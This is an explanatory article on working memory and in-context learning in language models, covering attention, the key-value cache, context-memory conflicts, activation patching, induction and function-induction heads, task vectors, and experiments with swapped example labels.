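# Working memory in language models: prompt examples, intermediate results and conflicts with pretrained knowledge

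## What a language model can hold while it answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It draws on two stores of information, its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they do not change while the model answers. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the next piece of output, including instructions, documents, examples, and what it has written so far. Pretrained knowledge is what a model can state without finding it in the context (many papers call this parametric knowledge, or simply memory). Working memory is information the model can use only because it is in the current context or in the internal states computed from that context. The term comes from psychology and only partly fits language models.

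A short prompt shows how much of an answer can hang on the context:

> Two lamps → EUR 10. Hallam's charges 15 for delivery. Three desks at 40 make 120. Three desks, delivered →

A capable model continues with "EUR 135". The weights supply the English and the arithmetic, and the rest comes from the prompt. "Two lamps → EUR 10" is an example, an input with its answer (papers also say "demonstration" or "shot"). Without it, the model can still reach 135, but the prompt no longer shows the answer's format, so "135 euros" or a whole sentence would fit equally well. The delivery charge is a stated fact. Hallam's is an invented shop, so the weights contain no information about it, and without that sentence the model can only guess the charge. "Make 120" is an intermediate result, a partial answer written out for use in a later step. Without it, the model has to multiply 3 by 40 again, which it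 can do because both numbers are still in the prompt. In longer problems, having intermediate results written out can determine whether the answer is right, which is one reason models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the final answer.

### From tokens to a prediction

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which treat the prompt as a row of positions, one per token. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream.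 Whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it, so the stream works as a small memory while the model processes a single token. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the vector is 12,288 numbers long and passes through 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. One of them, a small feed-forward network, works on every position separately. The other is attention, and it alone moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that run side by side. At the final arrow of the prompt, a head computes a vector called a query from the residual stream and compares it with a vector called a key at each position so far. The closer the match, the larger the share of attention that position gets. The head then takes a third kind of vector, a value, from every position in proportion to its share, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the arrow.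 For position *t*:

output(*t*) = Σ *a*(*t*, *j*) · value(*j*), summed over all positions *j* ≤ *t*

*a*(*t*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of [ query(*t*) · key(*j*) / √*d* ]

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax converts raw scores into positive shares that add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If a head gives a share of 0.9 to the token "15", the delivery charge, then that token's value vector makes up nine tenths of the mixture at the arrow.

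An attention head reads only from the current position and those before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The vector at "15" was therefore computed without any information about the desks, which come later in the text, so later positions have to combine the two.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token and adds it to the context. To produce the next token, the model runs through all its layers again, this time with "EUR" in the context.

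Recomputing all the earlier positions at each step would be wasteful, so the software stores their keys and values in the key-value cache. It can discard old queries because, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the formula for the current output contains the keys and values of every earlier token but only the current query. The cache physically holds most of a model's working memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls it "write-once per token and read-forever". Its size per token follows from the architecture. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, vectors of 128 numbers per head, and 2 bytes per number. Counting both keys and values, that makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. The furniture prompt, at about thirty tokens, needs about 10 megabytes. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes,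 compared with 140 for the model's weights, and at a million tokens the cache would be more than twice the size of the weights.

Cache entries don't change once they are written. If a later sentence in the prompt raises the delivery charge from 15 to 20, the entry for "15" stays in the cache beside the new one, and the model has to pick the right one when it attends to earlier tokens.

### Learning from the context

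Until 2020, researchers usually gave a language model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples and changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the task in the prompt instead, a method they called in-context learning. The model receives an instruction, some examples or both, and handles new cases by predicting what comes next, with no change to its weights. The idea was about a year older, but earlier results had been poor (4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries), and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, performed well enough to make the method useful.

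Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the model scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The test was closed-book, so the model had to answer from its weights, without a reference text. Since the examples answered other questions, the gain of nearly seven points from zero-shot to few-shot must have come from helping the model use what it had already learned, perhaps by showing what sort of answer was wanted.

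Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model that uses examples in its prompt is learning. Their term, "in-context learning", covers both a model that picks up a new task from scratch and one that only recognises a task it met in training. Both would produce high scores on familiar tasks, so those scores can't be used to tell them apart.

Learning in the weights and learning in the context also get in each other's way. Russin, Pavlick and Frank, in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, showed this in 2025 with small transformers that could do both. While the networks trained on a task, the researchers blocked attention to each example in the context with a certain probability. The more they blocked, the worse the networks generalised from a few examples and the more errors they made. Errors are what drive changes to the weights, so these networks later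 remembered more of the training items when the context was gone. Material that the context handles well leaves little behind in the weights. In a model that is merely answering questions, with no training under way, it leaves nothing at all, and the charge at Hallam's is lost when the conversation ends unless someone supplies it again. (Services do keep the cache of a shared opening, such as a standard set of instructions, and reuse it across requests, but only requests that contain the same text benefit.)

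### Three kinds of conflict

The delivery charge doesn't conflict with anything in the weights, but a document in the context that puts the Colosseum in Paris contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. This is called a context-memory conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traces such conflicts to two main causes. Either the world has changed since the training data were collected, or the context contains misinformation. The model should follow the document in the first case and distrust it in the second, but it can't tell from the contradiction alone which case it is in.

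Xu and colleagues distinguish context-memory conflict from two other types. In inter-context conflict, two pieces of the context disagree, such as two web pages that a search tool has retrieved. This can happen even on a subject the model has no pretrained knowledge of. Intra-memory conflict is an inconsistency inside the weights, usually caused by training text that contradicts itself. It shows up when a model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) adds that an experimenter can steer a context-memory conflict by adding context, whereas an intra-memory conflict arises without any.

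Whether a sentence creates a context-memory conflict depends on the model, because a sentence that contradicts what one model has learned may simply be new information to another. Test questions therefore have to match the knowledge of the model under test, as Xu and colleagues point out. The obvious way to do this is to first ask each question without a document, keep the questions the model answers firmly, and then add a document that contradicts those answers. The model's follow rate is the share of these conflicts in which it gives the document's answer. Whether a high follow rate is desirable depends on whether the document is accurate.

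*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports a test in which contradicting passages shifted a model's answers more for static facts than for facts that change over time. Augenstein's group at the University of Copenhagen ran the test, which also covered disputed facts, and measured how far each passage shifted the model's distribution of answers. One might expect the opposite result, with the weights giving way most easily where they are unsettled. The finding is a problem for systems that retrieve documents to update a model, since changeable facts most need updating. However, the distribution can shift a long way towards the document while the model still gives its old answer.

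### Log-probability and activation patching

Many experiments measure the probabilities behind a model's final answer. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. It is 0 for certainty, about −0.7 for an even chance and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. Researchers like this scale because the parts of a transformer add to logits, the scores that are converted into probabilities, and the same addition can change a probability by a little or a lot. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They most trust the difference between the log-probabilities of two rival answers, such as "Rome" and "Paris", but warn that this difference can also grow because the wrong answer has become less likely.

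Activation patching tests which internal states an answer depends on. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one state with the corresponding state from the first run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state contains information that distinguishes the two prompts.

A positive patching result is decent evidence about the prompts tested, but a negative result from a single site is only weak evidence that the site does not matter. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes a negative result to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which overlooks a case described by Heimersheim and Nanda. If two components produce an answer only in combination, copying either one from a working run into a failing run restores nothing, though both matter. Copying in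 the other direction, from the failing run into the working one, exposes both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching misses in an idealised case, in which the effect is a cubic polynomial in the patched states and the connection is affine (linear plus a constant). Patching one site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of that class of effects with two sites and 71.4% with five. The missed dimensions are the terms that multiply states from different sites.

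### The comparison with human working memory

In people, working memory holds information for seconds and lets them manipulate it, as in mental arithmetic. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. They write that the brain holds working memory in the sustained activity of neurons and long-term memory in the connections between them. In a model, activations then correspond to working memory and weights to long-term memory. The parallel captures important similarities. In both brains and models, the contents of working memory come and go without any change to the connections, and new input is combined there with old knowledge.

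The biology is less settled than the parallel suggests. Persistent firing during a delay has been the dominant account since recordings from monkeys in the 1970s, but *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* describes a competing account that is gaining support, in which short-lived changes at the synapses hold the information while the neurons are silent. If this account is right, human working memory is partly stored in the connections between neurons. A key-value cache doesn't involve sustained activity either. Once the model has computed the vectors, they stay in hardware memory until the model reads them.

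Language models differ more clearly from human working memory in how they forget. Human working memory fades and holds only a few items. In a standard transformer, nothing in the context window decays, and the entry for the first token is as exact after 100,000 further tokens as it was after one. Researchers who want fading have to add it. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) did so in a small model of 13.69 million weights, multiplying its attention by a factor that stays at full strength over the nearest tokens and then falls with distance. This helped the model learn language but made it worse at predicting how long people take to read.

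The exceptions are systems that save memory by storing keys and values at lower precision or by evicting some entries altogether. One method that Singh describes keeps only the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. Unlike a fading human memory, an evicted entry is lost all at once and cannot be recovered, and accuracy can fall abruptly when a question depends on a discarded passage. Even when every token stays readable, a model may fail to pick out the right one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) finds that interference between similar entries limits retrieval even when the input is well within the context window.

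Control is another weak point in the comparison with human working memory. Psychologists define working memory as including active control, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the ordinary context window as a passive, read-only buffer with no explicit way to select or transform what it holds. This is fair for text already in the window, but a model can still transform the window's contents by adding to them, as it does when it writes "make 120". That is the only way it can do so. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) instead compares how attention heads look back at earlier text with how people recall particular past events. This comparison suits a record that stays in place until a matching cue retrieves part of it.

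## Learning a false sum from examples: off-by-one addition

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that uses examples is learning a new task or recognising an old one. One way to find out is to test it on a task that its training text is very unlikely to have contained. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used addition examples whose answers are always one too high. The prompt gives "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and ends with "3+3=". A model that follows the examples answers 7 rather than the correct sum, 6.

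The experiment tested off-by-one addition on six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4), using 100 test prompts with up to 32 examples each and numbers from 0 to 999. The right answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so no model could score by copying it. Every model learned the rule to some degree, and more examples always helped. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with 8 examples. Gemma-2 needed more, getting 33% of single-digit sums right with 4 examples and 86% with 16.

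So the models can do more than recognise a task from training, though only the combination of steps was new. They could already add and count up by one.

### Copying a token: the induction head

Ye and colleagues propose an explanation that builds on a simpler circuit (the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour) called an induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text introduces someone called Edda Quillby and "Edda" appears again a page later, the induction head raises the probability that "Quillby" comes next, even though the weights contain nothing about this person.

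*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as two attention steps in successive layers. In the first, a head at the position of "Quillby" attends to the token just before it, "Edda", and copies it into the residual stream at "Quillby". In the second, a head at the later "Edda" attends to "Quillby", because that position carries a copied "Edda", and copies the token "Quillby" to the output. A single layer can't do this because the vector at "Quillby" has nothing in common with the vector at the second "Edda" until the first step has run.

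They also worked out how training produces the circuit, using a stripped-down transformer that had to return the label of an item listed in its prompt. When the weights started at zero, training could move them in only 19 independent directions, and the resulting circuit used only three of these. One made each label attend to its item, one matched the requested item to the right label, and one sent that label to the output. With the other sixteen held at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster. The time it took to form grew with the square of the context length.

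An induction head is no use for "3+3=" in the off-by-one test, since 7 is nowhere in the prompt to be copied.

### Copying an operation

To find out what produces the 7, Ye and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the copied state can affect only one chosen later component. They ran Gemma-2 on a prompt with true sums and on one with false sums, then copied the outputs of single heads from the true-sum run into the false-sum run. They measured the logit for 6 minus the logit for 7. Copying the output of head 7 in layer 39 alone undid 27% of the change that the false examples had caused in this difference.

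The search flagged 18 of the model's 672 heads, and the researchers propose that they work together like this:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already computed the ordinary answer, 2, as a prediction of the next token.
2. The next token is 3. At its position, eight *previous-token heads* attend back to the "=" and register the gap between the expected answer and the one in the prompt.
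3. At the final "=", after "3+3", six *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the examples, retrieve that gap and write "+1" into the residual stream, which by now holds a draft answer of 6.
4. Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine what is there into the output, 7.

The structure is the same as that of an induction head, in which one head writes information at an earlier position and a later head reads it. But a function induction head retrieves an operation, whose result depends on the number it is applied to, while an induction head retrieves a token and outputs it regardless of the question.

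Several heads carry out the operation together. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six function induction heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that requires no arithmetic, "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model should answer 3. One head raised the logit of the next number up, another lowered the logit of the number itself, a third lowered the logit of the number below it, and a fourth raised the logits of all larger digits. Together, the heads changed the model's answer from 3 to 4.

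To remove the six function induction heads, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from the run on ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Removing six random heads changed almost nothing. Setting the function induction heads' outputs to zero had the same effect as replacing them, which suggests that the replacement outputs were not themselves pushing the model towards the ordinary sum.

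The six heads are therefore necessary, but the 18 together are not quite sufficient. The full model favours 6 over 7 by 7.17 logits with true sums, and 7 over 6 by 1.26 with false sums. When the researchers knocked out everything outside the circuit, the circuit reproduced 78.4% of that shift and still favoured 6 by 0.56. Adding six more heads raises the figure to 89%, just enough to favour 7. One of the function induction heads is in layer 25, before the earliest previous-token head on the list, which is in layer 29, so it must get its information from components the search did not flag. The study also leaves the feed-forward layers mostly unexamined, and they may carry out the addition once the heads have supplied the "+1".

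Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral have the same three groups of heads, although the consolidation heads in Mistral are faint. Models probably also copy the right answer when it appears among the examples, since Mistral and Gemma-2 scored higher in those cases.

### Ciphers and base-8 addition

The same six heads in Gemma-2 also matter for other tasks that end in a shift. Ye and colleagues tested sums that were two too high, multiple-choice questions with every answer moved on by one letter, a Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, and addition in base 8. In all four, removing the heads cut accuracy sharply and moved the model back towards the unshifted answer. Some accuracy remained on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other components must contribute there. Deleting the heads that pick up false answers from a prompt, in order to make a model more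 truthful, would therefore also make it worse at ciphers.

Base-8 addition shows where the mechanism stops working. When two-digit numbers have a two-digit sum, you can find it in base 8 by adding as usual, then adding 2 if the units digits total 8 or more. The researchers gave Gemma-2 32 examples and then 100 test sums of each kind.

| Units digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Ordinary sum | What the model did in 100 sums |
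| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | Rightly kept the ordinary sum in 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Kept the ordinary sum in 68, changed only one digit in 16, changed both in 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Kept the ordinary sum in 83 |

The model could infer "add 2" from examples but not when to apply it. An overall accuracy score would hide this, because a model that always adds in base 10 still gets the right answer whenever the units don't carry.

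### Task vectors

In off-by-one addition, the heads carry the second step of a two-step task. For simpler tasks, a single internal state, called a task vector, can replace all the examples. For instance, researchers can give a model "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →" and save the vector at the last arrow. If they then insert it at the arrow in "big →", a prompt with no examples, the model can still give the opposite.

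Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector behaves like a single example that blends the others, pairing a weighted sum of their inputs with a sum of their outputs that uses the same weights. They derived this for transformers with simplified, linear attention that learn regression problems. Networks they trained on such problems developed the predicted structure.

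The idea has a testable consequence. Call the blended example (*x̄*, *ȳ*). A linear model that has seen only this pair answers a new input *x* with

prediction = *ȳ* · (*x̄* · *x*)

The term in brackets is a single number, so every input gets the same vector *ȳ*, made longer or shorter. A two-way rule, which turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", needs answers that point in different directions, and no single example of this kind can provide them. Dong and colleagues tested task vectors on such mappings in real language models and found that the vectors failed, as predicted. Inserting several vectors into a prompt that also contains examples improved results across a range of tasks.

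Taken literally, though, the formula would also rule out task vectors for the one-way list of opposites, since "dark" and "big" need different answers. Task vectors presumably work there because a trained model already has the opposites in its weights, so the vector only has to indicate which relation is wanted. The linear theory doesn't include this stored knowledge.

In Llama-2, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the heads that carry task vectors and the function induction heads behind off-by-one addition. The task-vector heads for one-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital, lie before layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. The researchers guess that the model uses the late heads only when a second step depends on the result of a first.

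### Several circuits for the same ability

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found even more variety in networks with just two layers. They trained the networks to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

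The network can do this well in two ways. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence. The first method needs less evidence, but the second also works on chains that were not in its training data. Each method has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, and the researchers traced a separate circuit for each of the four methods.

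The counting circuit is an induction head that averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the lookup circuit, the first layer gathers pairs of neighbouring states, and the second layer pools them over the whole sequence into a task vector that identifies the chain. A feed-forward layer then uses this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities.

The number of chains in the training data determines which circuit the network ends up using. With few chains, it memorises them. Above a first threshold, it learns to count, but gradually returns to memorising if training goes on long enough. Above a second threshold, it seems to keep counting indefinitely. So the same architecture can either recognise a task or learn one, the two possibilities Brown and colleagues had in mind, depending on the diversity of its training data. A large language model may well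 do both, since it is trained on some tasks that recur constantly and others that hardly ever do.

### Bayesian inference or gradient descent

Two theories try to say what in-context learning amounts to, whatever the circuit. According to the first, the model performs Bayesian inference. It treats the examples as evidence about which task it is facing and averages over the possibilities:

P(answer | examples, question) = Σ P(answer | task, question) · P(task | examples), summed over all tasks

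This predicts that a few examples are enough for a familiar task, that an unlikely task takes more, and that a task with zero prior probability can't be learned from any number of examples. Gemma-2's slow climb from 33% to 86% fits if ordinary addition starts out much more likely than off-by-one addition. But "1+1=3" has zero probability under correct arithmetic, so strict reasoning would rule out ordinary addition after that single example. The model's prior would therefore have to allow for typing errors and wrong sums, which is plausible for a model trained on web text.

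Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with four Bayesian predictors, one for each strategy, and the networks' outputs came close to one predictor after another as training went on. This is good evidence that the theory describes the outputs, but the theory explains little about the mechanism, because lookup and counting can both be called Bayesian. They differ in the prior, which covers only the training chains for lookup and the whole family of possible chains for counting.

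On the rival view, the forward pass imitates training. Take the task of finding a matrix *W* that turns each example input *xᵢ* into its output *yᵢ*. Start with *W* = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, on the squared error. With step size η, the new matrix and its prediction for a new input *x* are

*W′* = η Σ *yᵢ xᵢ*ᵀ

*W′x* = η Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

An attention head without the softmax also computes the second line, with *x* as the query, the *xᵢ* as keys and the *yᵢ* as values. An attention layer can therefore have the same effect as a training step on a temporary *W* without changing its own weights. Dong and colleagues build on this result. In their analysis, a network that reads inputs and outputs as separate tokens uses its first layer to join them and the remaining layers for descent steps. The theory predicts that extra layers should improve the fit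 to the examples, and that examples more similar to the question should count for more. It also explains why task vectors fail on two-way mappings.

The off-by-one circuit somewhat resembles gradient descent. A gradient step starting from ordinary addition would use the difference between the prompt's answer and the predicted one, and the previous-token heads seem to register this difference. This is only a resemblance, since a head can pass on "+1" without computing any gradient.

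The theories agree on noiseless regression with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, where gradient descent run to convergence gives the same answer as the Bayesian average. Their predictions differ when a network has trained on only a few tasks. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only those tasks will treat a new task as the closest familiar one, whereas gradient descent starting from zero will fit the examples it is given. Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on few chains treated new sequences as if they came from familiar chains, while networks trained on many chains did not. Neither theory seems to fully explain every model.

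### Benchmarks of learning new rules from context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger rules than "add one", such as the legal system of an invented country or the syntax of a new programming language. Experts wrote its 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks from material that is invented, altered or too obscure for a model to have learned. The inputs average 10,400 tokens. A model without access to the context solved under 1% of the tasks.

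With the context, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of any of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%, and the average was 17.2%. The scores date from February 2026, and developers have since replaced all the leading models. The scores also understate how much the models got right, because a task has 16.6 requirements on average and an answer that misses one counts as a failure. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

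For each model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the context, and at least 60% misapplied something (many did both). In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to call a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call it, but its own plan left out the airspace request that the manual required. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where they had to discover a rule from data or a simulation, as in off-by-one addition but on a much larger scale.

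Models fail at these tasks even though the information they need is almost always available. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items needed for a correct answer to something in the task or the context, usually an explicit statement, and found that only 0.4% could not be derived. Twelve methods meant to help models use their context did little better than giving them the full text. Models also do poorly when the context includes images. On *CLBench-V*, a 2026 benchmark that mixes text and images, the best of six models scored 0.2847 out of 1.

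Other benchmarks measure whether a model improves with practice, which requires it to keep a record of earlier attempts. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with plain in-context learning and 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 also earned a higher average reward without an added memory system (0.189) than with one (0.148), although its average gain was larger with the memory system.

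In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game ten times, with access to the rulebook and a directory for notes. The score is the number of objectives, out of 21, achieved in the better of the last two games. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with that of a model that plays only two games. In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. The human figure may be somewhat too high, because Epoch AI measures people's learning against their own first two games, which they knew would not count.

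## Examples with swapped labels: when they override learned meanings

In off-by-one addition, the examples contradicted arithmetic. Examples can also contradict the meaning of a word. Suppose a model has to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones, and an experimenter swaps the labels in the prompt:

> "A joy from start to finish." → negative
>
> "Two hours I will never get back." → positive
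>
> "Funny, warm and beautifully acted." → negative
>
> "Dull and far too long." →

The last review is a complaint, so pretrained knowledge favours "negative", but the examples favour "positive" because they attach that label to bad reviews. This is a context-memory conflict about how a word is used rather than about a fact. Because there are only two labels, every answer agrees with exactly one of the two sources, so the follow rate is 100% minus the accuracy by ordinary meanings. A model that ignores the examples might score 90% by those meanings, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that applies the swapped labels perfectly scores 0%.

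### Random labels

The debate began when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones, a milder change than swapping them. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. They ran each model with a direct method, which compares the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which compares the probability of the text given each label. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

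Even prompts in which every label was wrong worked better than prompts with no examples. Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

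Random labels are a weak test of that claim, because in a two-label task half of them are right by chance. The prompt then contains noise but no rival rule, and a model can fall back on what it already knows. The averages also hid a lot. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a similar experiment on 17 classification datasets, with a straight line fitted to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (percentage of correct labels)

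The slope β₁ was about 0.31, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered performance by about 31 points. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, did 80 points worse with wrong labels than with correct ones. The slopes were flattest on tasks that the models could hardly do at all, where it made no difference whether the labels were correct. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for part of their results, also flattened the slope.

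Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as answers. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, random labels lowered the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the correct label by 0.51 on average. A drop of that size would lower a probability from 90% to 54%, which can leave the answer unchanged. The drop grew with the number of examples, so a test with 16 examples understates it.

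They also built a task that no training text could have contained. Using labelled examples of private messages between two of the researchers, the models had to work out which researcher had written a new message. All but one of the models did better than chance. A model can do this only by using the pairing of texts and labels, so the strict claim that models never learn it from the prompt is wrong.

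### Swapped labels and model size

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on examples that contradicted their pretrained knowledge. They used six two-label tasks with 16 examples per label, swapped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. With every label swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the swapped labels 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, so the examples made them rely less on the ordinary meanings but did not lead them to adopt the new ones.

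Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override learned meanings emerges with size. Part of this argument is circular, because the paper counts even the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights) as small on the grounds that it behaves like the small ones. OpenAI has also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The cleanest comparison is within PaLM, whose three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) differ only in size.

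Post-training also affected how models handled swapped labels. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, never fell below chance, even when all the example labels were wrong. Yet it was better than plain PaLM at learning meaningless labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, with an advantage of 9.6 points at 8 billion weights. So a model can be good at learning arbitrary labels and still fail to follow labels that contradict what the words mean.

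Kossen and colleagues dispute the size claim. In their tests, smaller models also learned swapped labels to some extent, and large ones did not override their training completely. Even when examples filled the context window, the models remained less certain about swapped labels than about ordinary ones, and the gap had stopped shrinking. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but stopped helping once there were enough examples. They learned the neutral labels "A" and "B" faster than swapped labels and more slowly than ordinary ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for positive.

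The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues counted how often models gave the swapped label, while Kossen and colleagues also measured how confident the models were. A model can give the swapped label most of the time and still assign more probability to the ordinary one than the examples justify. Both studies tested models from 2020 to 2023, which developers have since replaced.

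### Recognising a task and learning one

These results make more sense if examples show both which answers are possible and which answer goes with which text. Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguished these two roles as task recognition and task learning. Random labels disrupt only task learning, and a model with relevant pretrained knowledge can do the task without it. With labels like "foo" and "bar", the model needs task learning. With swapped labels, task recognition still supplies the words "positive" and "negative", but the pairing in the prompt conflicts with the one learned in pretraining.

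Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two jobs to different attention heads. They scored each head by what it adds to the residual stream at the last position, a vector *a*. For a positive review, the scores are

recognition = ‖*Pa*‖

learning = *a* · (*u*₊ − *u*₋) / ‖*Pa*‖

Here *u*₊ and *u*₋ are the vectors the model uses to compute the logits of "positive" and "negative", and *P* projects *a* onto the plane that contains both. A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the two labels and away from the rest of the vocabulary. A head with a high learning score favours the correct label over the wrong one.

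They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama-3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the model answered with one of the task's labels only about 20% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Without the learning heads, that share dropped by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. Results from two altered prompts supported the division. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no pairing to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing the heads that recognised the original labels also had little effect. Induction heads mostly belong with the recognition heads.

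It is less certain that the learning heads learn the pairing from the examples. They attend mainly to the text of the new review, while the recognition heads attend to the labels in the examples. A model has to work out whether a review is favourable before it can apply either the ordinary or the swapped labels, so removing a head that did only this would also hurt performance.

### Small models and the "semantic override rate"

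Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models can't adopt swapped labels at all. The study gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights up to eight examples in each of eight tasks. Its main evidence is a measure called the semantic override rate, which was exactly zero for every model and task. The paper defines it as

P(answer = true label and answer = inverted label)

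With two labels, the inverted label is always the false one, so no answer can match both the true and the inverted label. The same holds for the study's tasks with three and four labels, where every label is replaced by a different one. The rate of answers that match both is therefore zero by definition, whether a model applies the swapped labels perfectly or ignores them, so it provides no evidence about the models.

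The paper's accuracy figures are more useful, because in a two-label task they give the follow rate. These are the results for SST-2, leaving out answers that were neither label:

| Model | Follow rate, 1 swapped example | 4 examples | 8 examples | Accuracy with 8 correct examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without post-training | 22% | 34% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 31% | 53% | 93% |
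| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24% | 32% | 44% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13% | 19% | 39% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 35% | 48% | 94% |
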